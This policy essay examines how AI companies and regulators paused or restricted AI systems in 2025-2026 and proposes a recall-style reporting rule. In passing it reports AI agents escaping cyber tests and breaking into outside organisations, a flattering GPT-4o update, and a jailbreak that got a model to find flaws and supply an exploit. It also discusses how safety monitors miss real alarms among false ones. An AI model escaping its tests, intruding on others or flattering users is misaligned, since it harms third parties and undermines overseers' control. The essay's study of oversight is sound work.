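At 6 p.m. on a Tuesday, the pharmacists report ten unsafe answers out of 500. At that rate, about 80 of the day's 4,000 patients probably received unsafe answers. The safety officer switches off dose answers at 6.12 p.m., and the company sends all 4,000 patients a warning by 8 p.m. All ten unsafe answers concerned children, so nurses telephone the children's families first.

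On Wednesday, engineers find that Monday night's update reads children's weights in pounds as if they were kilograms. It treated a child of 44 pounds (20 kilograms) as weighing 44 kilograms and recommended more than twice the correct dose. The update also saved the wrong weights in patients' records, so the previous version would repeat the mistake. The engineers therefore also restore the records from an earlier copy.

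On Thursday, testers find seven unsafe answers to 3,000 new questions, many about children. The medical director and one of the outside doctors approve the return on Friday afternoon, a few hours before the review date. Over the weekend, a tenth of patients can ask about doses again, and the pharmacists check all of the roughly 400 answers produced each day. They find one unsafe answer, and everyone else regains access on Monday.

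Without the pause, the faulty version would have given about 240 unsafe answers by Friday evening. The plan could not undo the doses that children had taken on Tuesday. The company could detect the next fault sooner by checking a sample of 500 twice a day, but this would double the pharmacists' work and roughly double the false alarms.

### A false alarm

Some months later, the pharmacists find exactly five unsafe answers. The safety officer doesn't answer the phone, so the deputy switches off dose answers at 6.14 p.m. The unsafe answers concern different medicines and have no obvious common cause, and nobody has changed the software that week.

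The company calls in ten pharmacists, who spend about five hours checking another 1,500 of the day's answers. They find three unsafe ones, the number expected at the normal rate, compared with about 15 if the rate had risen to 1 per cent. The next morning, the two outside doctors agree that the service meets the condition for ending a false alarm, and dose answers return at noon.

The pause has lasted nearly 18 hours, and about 3,000 questions have gone to the leaflet or the nurses instead. The company tells the regulator that the alarm was false, but it still contacts the eight patients who received unsafe answers. It leaves the trigger at five because it expected a false alarm about every nine months. Three false alarms in quick succession would suggest the normal rate of unsafe answers was higher than the company thought.

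## What happened when AI companies paused or restricted their systems?

Unlike the company with the medical-advice service, most AI companies that stopped something in 2025 and 2026 had no plan until a problem arose. The table covers thirteen decisions and counts a trigger as written only if someone had published it beforehand, so a company with a good internal plan may look less prepared than it was.

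| Case | What stopped | What set it off | Written trigger? | Who decided | Goal and exit condition | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Public use of an update | Excessive flattery | No | OpenAI | Restore earlier behaviour; no condition for the update's return | Permanent |
| Grok, January 2026 | Some image editing | Sexual images of real people | No | xAI | Prevent such images; no exit condition | Open-ended |
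| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All customers' access | A way round the safeguards | No | US Commerce Secretary | Keep the models from foreign military intelligence; no published exit condition | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Full public launch | A government request | No | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, mid-2026 | Internal use | Problems during limited use | No | OpenAI | Fix the problems; tests of the changes | Not stated |
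| OpenAI training, August 2026 | Training of models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | No | OpenAI | Tighten security; exit condition unclear | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run, August 2026 | Training | The same incident | No | OpenAI | More evidence that the model would behave as intended | Until 28 August |
| Astra, from 7 August 2026 | Training and testing that fell short of new security rules | Possible Critical ability in cyberattacks | Yes | OpenAI | Meet the new rules, job by job | Varied |
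| Anthropic's tests and training, summer 2026 | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Breaches of three organisations | No | Anthropic | Improve security; exit condition unclear | Several weeks |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Training of frontier models | A model in training got onto the internet | Only for the single run | OpenAI | Repair the safeguards; OpenAI's own tests | 11 days |
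| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned public release | Researchers' safety concerns | Only a general promise | OpenAI | Not stated | Open-ended |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of main training | No incident | No | Anthropic | Better security and alignment; Anthropic must be satisfied | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's newer models, November 2026 | General release | Weak detection of misuse | No | Anthropic | Better detection, as judged by Anthropic | Open-ended |

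The "Who decided" column mostly names companies because they rarely said which person gave the order.

### GPT-4o and Grok

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version for everyone, which took about a day.

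OpenAI published a frank account of its decision a week after the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results. None of the formal tests measured flattery. OpenAI relied on these results and launched the model. Afterwards it promised to hold back future launches over behaviour problems, even if it could not measure them precisely.

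The withdrawal was easy because OpenAI had an earlier version that people already liked. But there was no written trigger, and the decision took a weekend. That delay is tolerable when a model flatters users, but would be far too long if it were helping someone design a pathogen.

xAI took longer to find a measure that matched the harm. From late December 2025, people on the social network X used its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but anyone could still make images in Grok's separate app. The limit probably reduced the number of images and made offenders easier to identify. It did nothing to stop a subscriber from doing the same thing. Five days later, X announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes for anyone,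 subscribers included. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

If xAI had first written down a goal such as "no sexual images of real people", it could have seen immediately that charging for the feature would not achieve it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test the model and had approved its release. Three days after the release, at 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign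 employees, could use the models, so it restricted internal use as well as public release.

Lutnick had the legal power to issue the order, but there were no published criteria for when to use it. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used that power. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, by the security company Bright Defense, says the government did not disclose what evidence it needed for such an order or any way to appeal. Six days after the order, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*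 (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, told Lutnick that this new use of export controls raised important questions for the whole American AI industry.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company understood that somebody had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen this method reveal a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

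Researchers at Amazon had reported the method. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, adds that in one case the model also provided an exploit, a working way to use a flaw in an attack. Providing an exploit is more serious than finding a flaw, but Anthropic maintained that the method did not give anyone abilities unique to its strongest models.

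Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, because applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. This is a sound criticism of the trigger, although Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making it and Lutnick may have known things he could not publish. If every model has some narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic believes, finding one does not distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Anthropic then began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would have been more useful before 12 June.

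The order was also broader than the rule it relied on. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time.

The government did not publish a condition for lifting the order when it issued it. The closest thing to one was a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser, quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Sacks hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem, the government would lift the control and Fable would return to general release. Events followed that sequence, with one step in between. In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to listed American organisations,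 including ones that run critical infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the permission also covered their foreign employees.

Lutnick lifted the control on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got both models back the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Poireault reports that, by Anthropic's count, the new classifier blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also said that government testers had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

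If the classifier blocks 99 per cent of attempts, somebody who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and Anthropic can close an account after the first few. Anthropic also said that whatever got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. One drawback is that the classifier blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before.

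Lutnick's letter lifting the control listed promises that went beyond the jailbreak. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for future models. A company that wants its product back can't easily refuse extra conditions. This is a practical reason to publish the condition for lifting a restriction at the start, so that everyone can see any later additions.

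OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order, and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A company can refuse a request, at least in theory. But unlike an order, a request may leave no letter for lawyers and members of Congress to question.

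### The warning signs in May

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents belonging to several companies got out onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face. It detected an intruder about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

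OpenAI had an earlier chance in May, when its engineers noticed the unauthorised traffic whose seriousness only the July audit revealed.

A written trigger might not have helped. If OpenAI had already had the rule "pause the tests if agents seriously breach their restrictions", an engineer looking at a few strange connections in May would still have had to decide whether they amounted to a serious breach. Nobody understood that at the time, so the rule would have gone unused for the same two months.

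A better rule would require less judgment from the person who sees the signal. For example, a company could stop any test that contacts an address outside its approved list, unless the person who designed the test can explain the connection within an hour. The test would also stop if the designer couldn't be reached. The engineer would only need to compare an address with a list, and the explanation would come from the designer, who is most likely to understand the connection.

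Even this rule needs someone who can tell real alarms from false ones. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. If a monitor had wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, staff would have had to read about 141 false alarms along with a handful of real ones. A tired reviewer who has just dismissed 80 false alarms can easily dismiss a real one. CDC had a similar difficulty in 1976, when one case of paralysis in Minnesota attracted no interest until there were others to compare it with.

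The reviewer therefore needs to know what the agents were allowed to do, have time to find out what they did, and be able to ask whether other teams have seen the same thing. If five teams each see one odd connection, each may treat it as a fault in its own software.

Anthropic responded by halting external cyber tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. The restriction was well aimed because it stopped the kind of work that had caused the harm without affecting customers' access. But companies also use cyber tests to learn whether a new model is dangerous, so a company that suspends them should hold back any release that depends on their results.

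### OpenAI's pauses in August

For two weeks, OpenAI paused training of models meant for release. It also partially halted Astra and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, when it decided it had enough evidence to start.

The Astra decision is the only one of the thirteen that clearly followed from a capability threshold. OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached the Critical level, which was more cautious than its framework required. However, OpenAI had to improvise much of the response.

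No threshold of that kind covered the other two stops. Safety frameworks mostly deal with what a model can do. The Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI's agents would do things nobody had authorised, and that the company's isolation and monitoring could not prevent them. A model can behave like that at any level of ability, although a more capable one does more damage. A company that uses only capability thresholds as triggers has therefore prepared for a fairly small share of the pauses it may need.

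OpenAI wanted evidence before starting the large run, which was a better condition for ending the pause than a fixed two weeks. But only OpenAI could judge whether it had enough evidence, and it had several reasons to decide that it did. It could have published the tests the model had to pass and a date for reporting the results.

A smaller pause involved an internal OpenAI model built for long tasks and ended once the company had tested its changes. The pause affected few people, and OpenAI learned about the problems before outside users had the model. But IT Brief New Zealand quoted OpenAI's own account, which omits who stopped the model and how long the pause lasted.

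### September's pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause followed the September breach, when a training run continued for hours after an alert. A person was looking at the alert, but the automatic stop failed. In May, by contrast, the company had nobody who understood the signal.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to the individual run. The company had no published rule that one such breach should halt frontier training more widely, and it decided on the wider halt after the breach.

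The wider pause was reasonable if other runs relied on the same barrier. A plan could require that when a shared barrier fails, every run that relies on it stops until somebody has tested the repair.

News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had voiced safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a launch is much easier than withdrawing a released model, because no outside users depend on the unreleased model or need a fallback, and none have read answers that would have to be recalled.

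As with GPT-4o, people who had worked with the model were uneasy about how it behaved. OpenAI launched anyway in April 2025, but in September 2026 it stopped. It may have been keeping the promise it made after GPT-4o. But unauthorised actions are also much more alarming than flattery, and OpenAI had just spent a summer explaining its agents' behaviour to the public. Two cases are too few to tell whether the company had become better at listening to its testers or was under more pressure to be careful.

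That promise was also too general for outsiders to predict the decision from it. It did not specify how much unauthorised behaviour OpenAI would tolerate, or what GPT-6.1 Astra would have to do before the company released it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November differs from nearly everything else in the table because no incident or test result prompted it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In a post that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces, Amodei said the delay would last "at least six weeks" and was meant to improve the model's security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest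 AI model over safety concerns*, he said that the decision did not follow from any particular security incident or concern, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

When Anthropic postponed training its next generation of AI, nothing already running stopped. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that customers kept their models and smaller-scale research continued. Pausing this early is still valuable because it gives the company time to improve security before there are model weights to steal.

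Unlike most of the others, the delay has both a goal and a review date. But its exit condition is weak because it calls for better security and better alignment without specifying how much better. Anthropic could truthfully claim some progress on both after six weeks of almost any work. It could have set a condition that it might not meet, such as having an outside team try for a month to steal a dummy set of weights and fail.

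Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The blog also found an earlier mention of the pause in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. There, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

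The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The prospectus also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it to the public. But it cannot confirm when training begins or whether the security work was good enough. METR would be well placed to check, because its researchers had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for a study of how fast the company was developing AI. Anthropic could let them confirm the start date and read the security results.

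thezvi raises a related objection. In the essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how he would work out that this had happened. The promise has an action, but its trigger is a change of mind by the person who makes it.

Amodei announced two other measures at the same time, including a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker says the hold covers new frontier models in general, while Tech Trenches says it covers some newer ones. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

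The other measure restricts internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Unlike in most of the thirteen decisions, the company has announced in advance both what starts the restriction and when it ends. But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and the rule is easy to drop because Amodei calls it an experiment.

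### Written triggers and improvised pauses

One of the thirteen decisions, the 7 August decision on Astra, followed a written trigger. Two others had a partial basis in writing. In the September pause, a rule covered the single run, and in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had made a general promise. As far as the public record shows, people improvised the other ten.

Improvised stops can be sensible, as were the return to the old GPT-4o and Anthropic's halt to the tests that had gone wrong. The count is also not evidence that companies ignore their triggers, since several of these stops concerned dangers that nobody had written a trigger for. But outsiders could not have predicted the improvised stops and often cannot tell what ended them.

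The count is only as reliable as the accounts behind it, most of which come from the companies themselves. OpenAI described the reasons for its pauses, the repairs and the results of the tests that ended them. The August and September incidents received some outside scrutiny, but the long-horizon model has little documentation besides OpenAI's own account. Fable 5 is better documented because Anthropic and the government disagreed about it in public, which gave Anthropic a reason to publish what the government left out and members of Congress a reason to ask questions.

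The table omits unannounced cases, which could change the count in either direction. Routine pauses under written rules are probably more common than the table shows, because no company would issue a press release when, for example, an engineer stops a training run for twenty minutes under an internal rule, finds a harmless fault and restarts it. The table also omits cases where a trigger fired and nobody paused. Companies have even less reason to publish those, though they would best show whether triggers work.

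Some stops come to light late or by accident. After an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The break-in stayed out of public view for four months, so a pause certainly can too. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June. That would have been one of the longest delays in the table, but it is not included because too little is known about what triggered or ended it.

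## How does an AI company's position differ from a public agency's?

Of the thirteen AI pauses and restrictions of 2025 and 2026, a government ordered only one, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies imposed the other twelve on their own systems, though OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. With vaccines, by contrast, officials usually stop a product that somebody else makes.

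| | AI company | Public agency |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | It owns the system, and its contracts let it suspend customers | A statute, which also limits the power |
| Whom a decision binds | Its own staff and customers | Any company the statute covers |
| Information | Its own records, as the system produces them | What companies report, what it asks for, and the press |
| Speed | Minutes | Days at best, often months |
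| Cost of a false alarm | Lost revenue and customers | Little, since the company and its users bear most of it |
| Cost of a missed alarm | Lawsuits and a damaged reputation, though victims bear most of the harm | Public blame |
| Duty to give reasons | Usually none to the public | Usually written reasons that cite a law |
| Appeal | A complaint to the company, or a claim under the contract | A court |
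| Who can remove the decider | The board | Politicians |

The company is better placed in the first hours because it can cut off a research job in under a minute without needing a statute. An agency has to find a legal power that fits, and a court may later rule that the power didn't fit, as happened to Andrea Palm in Wisconsin.

The company also sees the data before a public agency does, but this helps only if somebody reads it. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that Brussels had learned of some escapes by AI agents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

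Both AI companies and public agencies can come under pressure to make a particular decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. David Sencer lost his job at the CDC after the swine flu programme.

### Who pays for the pause

The comparison with public health is weakest on revenue, because an AI company loses revenue when it pauses its own model, whereas CDC lost none when it suspended RotaShield. The swine flu programme comes closest to a company's position, because the officials who had to decide whether to stop it were also running it.

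In the earlier invented example, a $1 million pause that would avert $250 million of harm was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 0.4 per cent. If the company would bear only a tenth of that harm itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, the pause would avert only $25 million of harm to the company, and its break-even chance would be 4 per cent. A company that considers only its own interests would then keep running a system with a 2 per cent chance of danger, even though it ought to stop it.

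An agency can make the opposite mistake and pause a system too readily. If its officials expect blame for all of the harm but bear only a tenth of the cost of the pause, they will stop the system when the chance of danger is just 0.04 per cent.

Rivals' products can also make an AI company's pause less effective. During the Johnson & Johnson pause, Americans could get a different vaccine, which was good for them and for the vaccination campaign. But when an AI company withdraws a model that helps people attack computers, the attackers may switch to a rival's model that is just as helpful. If 80 per cent of them switch, the pause averts $50 million of harm instead of $250 million. The break-even chance is then 2 per cent, even for a company that counts all the harm.

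This argument applies only to dangers that the models share. If a company's agents are escaping from its tests, stopping them removes that danger whatever its rivals do. For shared dangers, an agency could in principle stop every model with the same ability, but the American order of June 2026 bound only Anthropic.

### What public bodies can do

| Measure | In force | Can officials stop a deployment? | What else it does |
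|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, on the European market | Requires risk reduction and incident reports |
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | 2 December 2026 | The law itself forbids them | Lets people complain or sue |
| EU data protection law | 2018 | Yes, by limiting the use of personal data | Allows fines |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | Makes companies follow their own frameworks |
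| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | Much the same as California |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | August 2025 | The law itself forbids one use | Allows fines |
| US executive order on AI testing | 2 June 2026 | No | Invites companies to give early access |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No | Records voluntary promises |

The US government can also use export controls, as it did against Anthropic.

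### The European Commission

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

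The Commission can ask a company for documents, stating its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. It can then conduct its own evaluation of the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may then ask the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article calls this a "request", the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The Commission can make any commitments the company offers in these talks legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

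Article 93 is vague about when a model can be withdrawn. For measures to reduce a risk, it requires a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation. Its only condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall is "where necessary and appropriate", which is hardly more precise than Nvidia's promise to pause "when necessary". Article 93 also sets no condition for a model's return.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins. On 6 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it still had to ask how many incidents there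 had been and which had happened in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings, perhaps not until January, although a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers those incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt it applies. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act does apply once a model escapes from its test and affects the European market. This is a reasonable reading, but no court has ruled on it. Even on that reading, the Act would cover the consequences of an escape but not the training or testing that led to it. Seven of the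 thirteen AI stops concerned only training, testing or internal use, where the Commission's power is weakest.

By contrast, since 2 December 2026 EU law has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. Under such a rule, a service like Grok's image editor in January 2026 would have been illegal from the start, without an official having to weigh the evidence first. A fixed ban suits this harm because hardly anyone defends the use, but it would work badly for cybersecurity, where the same ability helps both attackers and defenders.

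### American states

California's Senate Bill 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

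A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make the promises in them vaguer. A company breaks the law if its framework says that it will withdraw a model under stated conditions and it fails to do so, but the attorney general has little to enforce if the framework says that the company "may consider" a pause.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 report by the legal news service Mondaq.

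An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and bars them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. A company can still offer a general chatbot in Illinois, but not as a therapist.

### The executive order and the White House accord

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 about testing AI models before release. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

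The order lets officials examine a model but gives them no power to block it. If they find something alarming, they can only ask the company to wait or use another law. They used another law against Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considers the order significant because it builds lasting institutions, including tests run by the National Security Agency. A later president or Congress could make participation compulsory without first creating the tests.

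Secrecy makes the scheme hard to judge. In September, a coalition used a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) to ask Trump to release the framework. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a company could otherwise train its model on them, but that reason does not apply to rules about who decides, how long a review may take or how a company can object.

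The White House accord covers more of what happens inside a company but is no more binding. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name an overseer. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could be useful if it were allowed to check whether a company paused when its own rules required it. The accord does not let the auditor or the government order a pause.

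### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took ChatGPT offline for four weeks in 2023. Unlike the American government in the Fable 5 case, it published detailed conditions for the service's return.

The case began with a bug on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The authority opened an investigation after reading about this in the press. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists broader suspicions that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, produced false statements about people, and did not check users' ages.

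On 30 March the authority's president, acting alone, signed an emergency order that temporarily forbade OpenAI to process the data of people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority limit or ban the use of personal data. ChatGPT cannot work without processing what its users type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The president's emergency orders lapse unless the authority's board ratifies them within 30 days, and the board ratified this one on 8 April. This procedure is close to the one recommended earlier for companies.

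A contributor to a mailing list run by Nexa, an Italian research centre on the internet and society, complained that the order gave no reasons for its urgency. The complaint was fair, because ChatGPT had been available for four months and most of the authority's objections had applied from the first day.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions after the authority met OpenAI's leaders by video on 5 April. Access could resume once OpenAI had met the first seven, due by 30 April. The table groups the conditions by subject.

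| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains on personal data, and show users the explanation | 30 April | Published the explanation and linked to it at sign-up |
| Let people object to the use of their data in training | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching correction |
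| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users their age and exclude minors | 30 April | Excluded children under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan to verify ages, for use by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods, then chose an outside firm |
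| Run a media campaign agreed with the authority | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices without agreeing them first |

OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

These were good exit conditions in that anyone could check most of them by visiting a website. But the authority did not test the changes before the service returned. OpenAI's age check was looser than the order's wording and relied on children giving their real age. None of the nine conditions concerned the bug that started the investigation. The authority seems to have used the leak as a chance to address problems it considered more important, much as the US government added new promises before it restored Fable 5.

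In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because Italy should have handed the case to Ireland. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish regulator had become the lead authority for its activities across Europe in February 2024. The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision had been the only final one of its kind in Europe.

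OpenAI's lawsuit concerned the 2024 decision, not the 2023 stop. The court also mentioned Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority take urgent temporary measures even when another country's authority leads the case, but found that it did not apply to the fine. The stop made OpenAI change its service within four weeks, while the attempt to punish the company took three years and failed.

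### The case against public authority

Agencies often know less than the companies they supervise. The American government's experience testing AI models is concentrated in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had voluntary agreements with several developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new reviews to draw on the center. But the Commerce Department consulted no other agency before it stopped Fable 5, so expertise elsewhere in government did not inform the decision.

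The evidence that agencies are slow is more mixed. The Commission needed months to collect basic facts, but the Italian authority acted ten days after the ChatGPT bug, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5's release. In both of the faster cases, one official could sign an order alone, and the reasons were thin. An agency can act quickly if the law lets it decide before it has a complete case, provided that somebody reviews the decision soon afterward.

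Political pressure may be the hardest problem to solve. An earlier draft of the June executive order gave the government 90 days with each model, but the final version allowed only 30. Trump was due to sign the earlier draft in May but delayed, which a consultant quoted by PPC Land attributes to objections from the industry and from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Semafor reported that Trump floated further controls after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, yet the Associated Press reported in late September that he had promised never to "stifle" AI. A company cannot plan around an authority whose willingness to act changes that quickly. European officials worry instead that opening an investigation could start a trade dispute, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

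These objections are stronger against giving an agency sole control of the first decision than against letting it review what a company has already done, because in a review the agency has more time and the company has to supply the facts.

### Recalls as a model

Product recalls already divide the work this way. An American company that learns of a possibly dangerous defect in a consumer product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. A carmaker that identifies a safety defect has five working days to tell the road safety agency. The company normally announces the recall and proposes the repair itself. If it refuses, the agency can investigate, hear the company's objections and order a recall.

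A similar rule for AI could work as follows:

1. The company pauses or restricts the model under its own plan. Within 24 hours, it tells the agency what it stopped, why, and what must be true before the model returns.
2. The agency has seven days to accept that condition or set a stricter one in writing. If it does nothing, the company's condition stands.
3. The company may resume once it has met the condition, unless the agency extends the pause. Each extension lapses after 30 days, and the company can challenge it in court.
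4. The company also reports serious alarms after which it decided not to pause. The agency can then order the pause that the company declined to make.

The last step matters most because, if companies reported only their pauses, the agency would hear from the cautious ones and learn nothing about alarms that others had ignored. Companies are also most likely to err when they decide not to pause, because they have revenue at stake.

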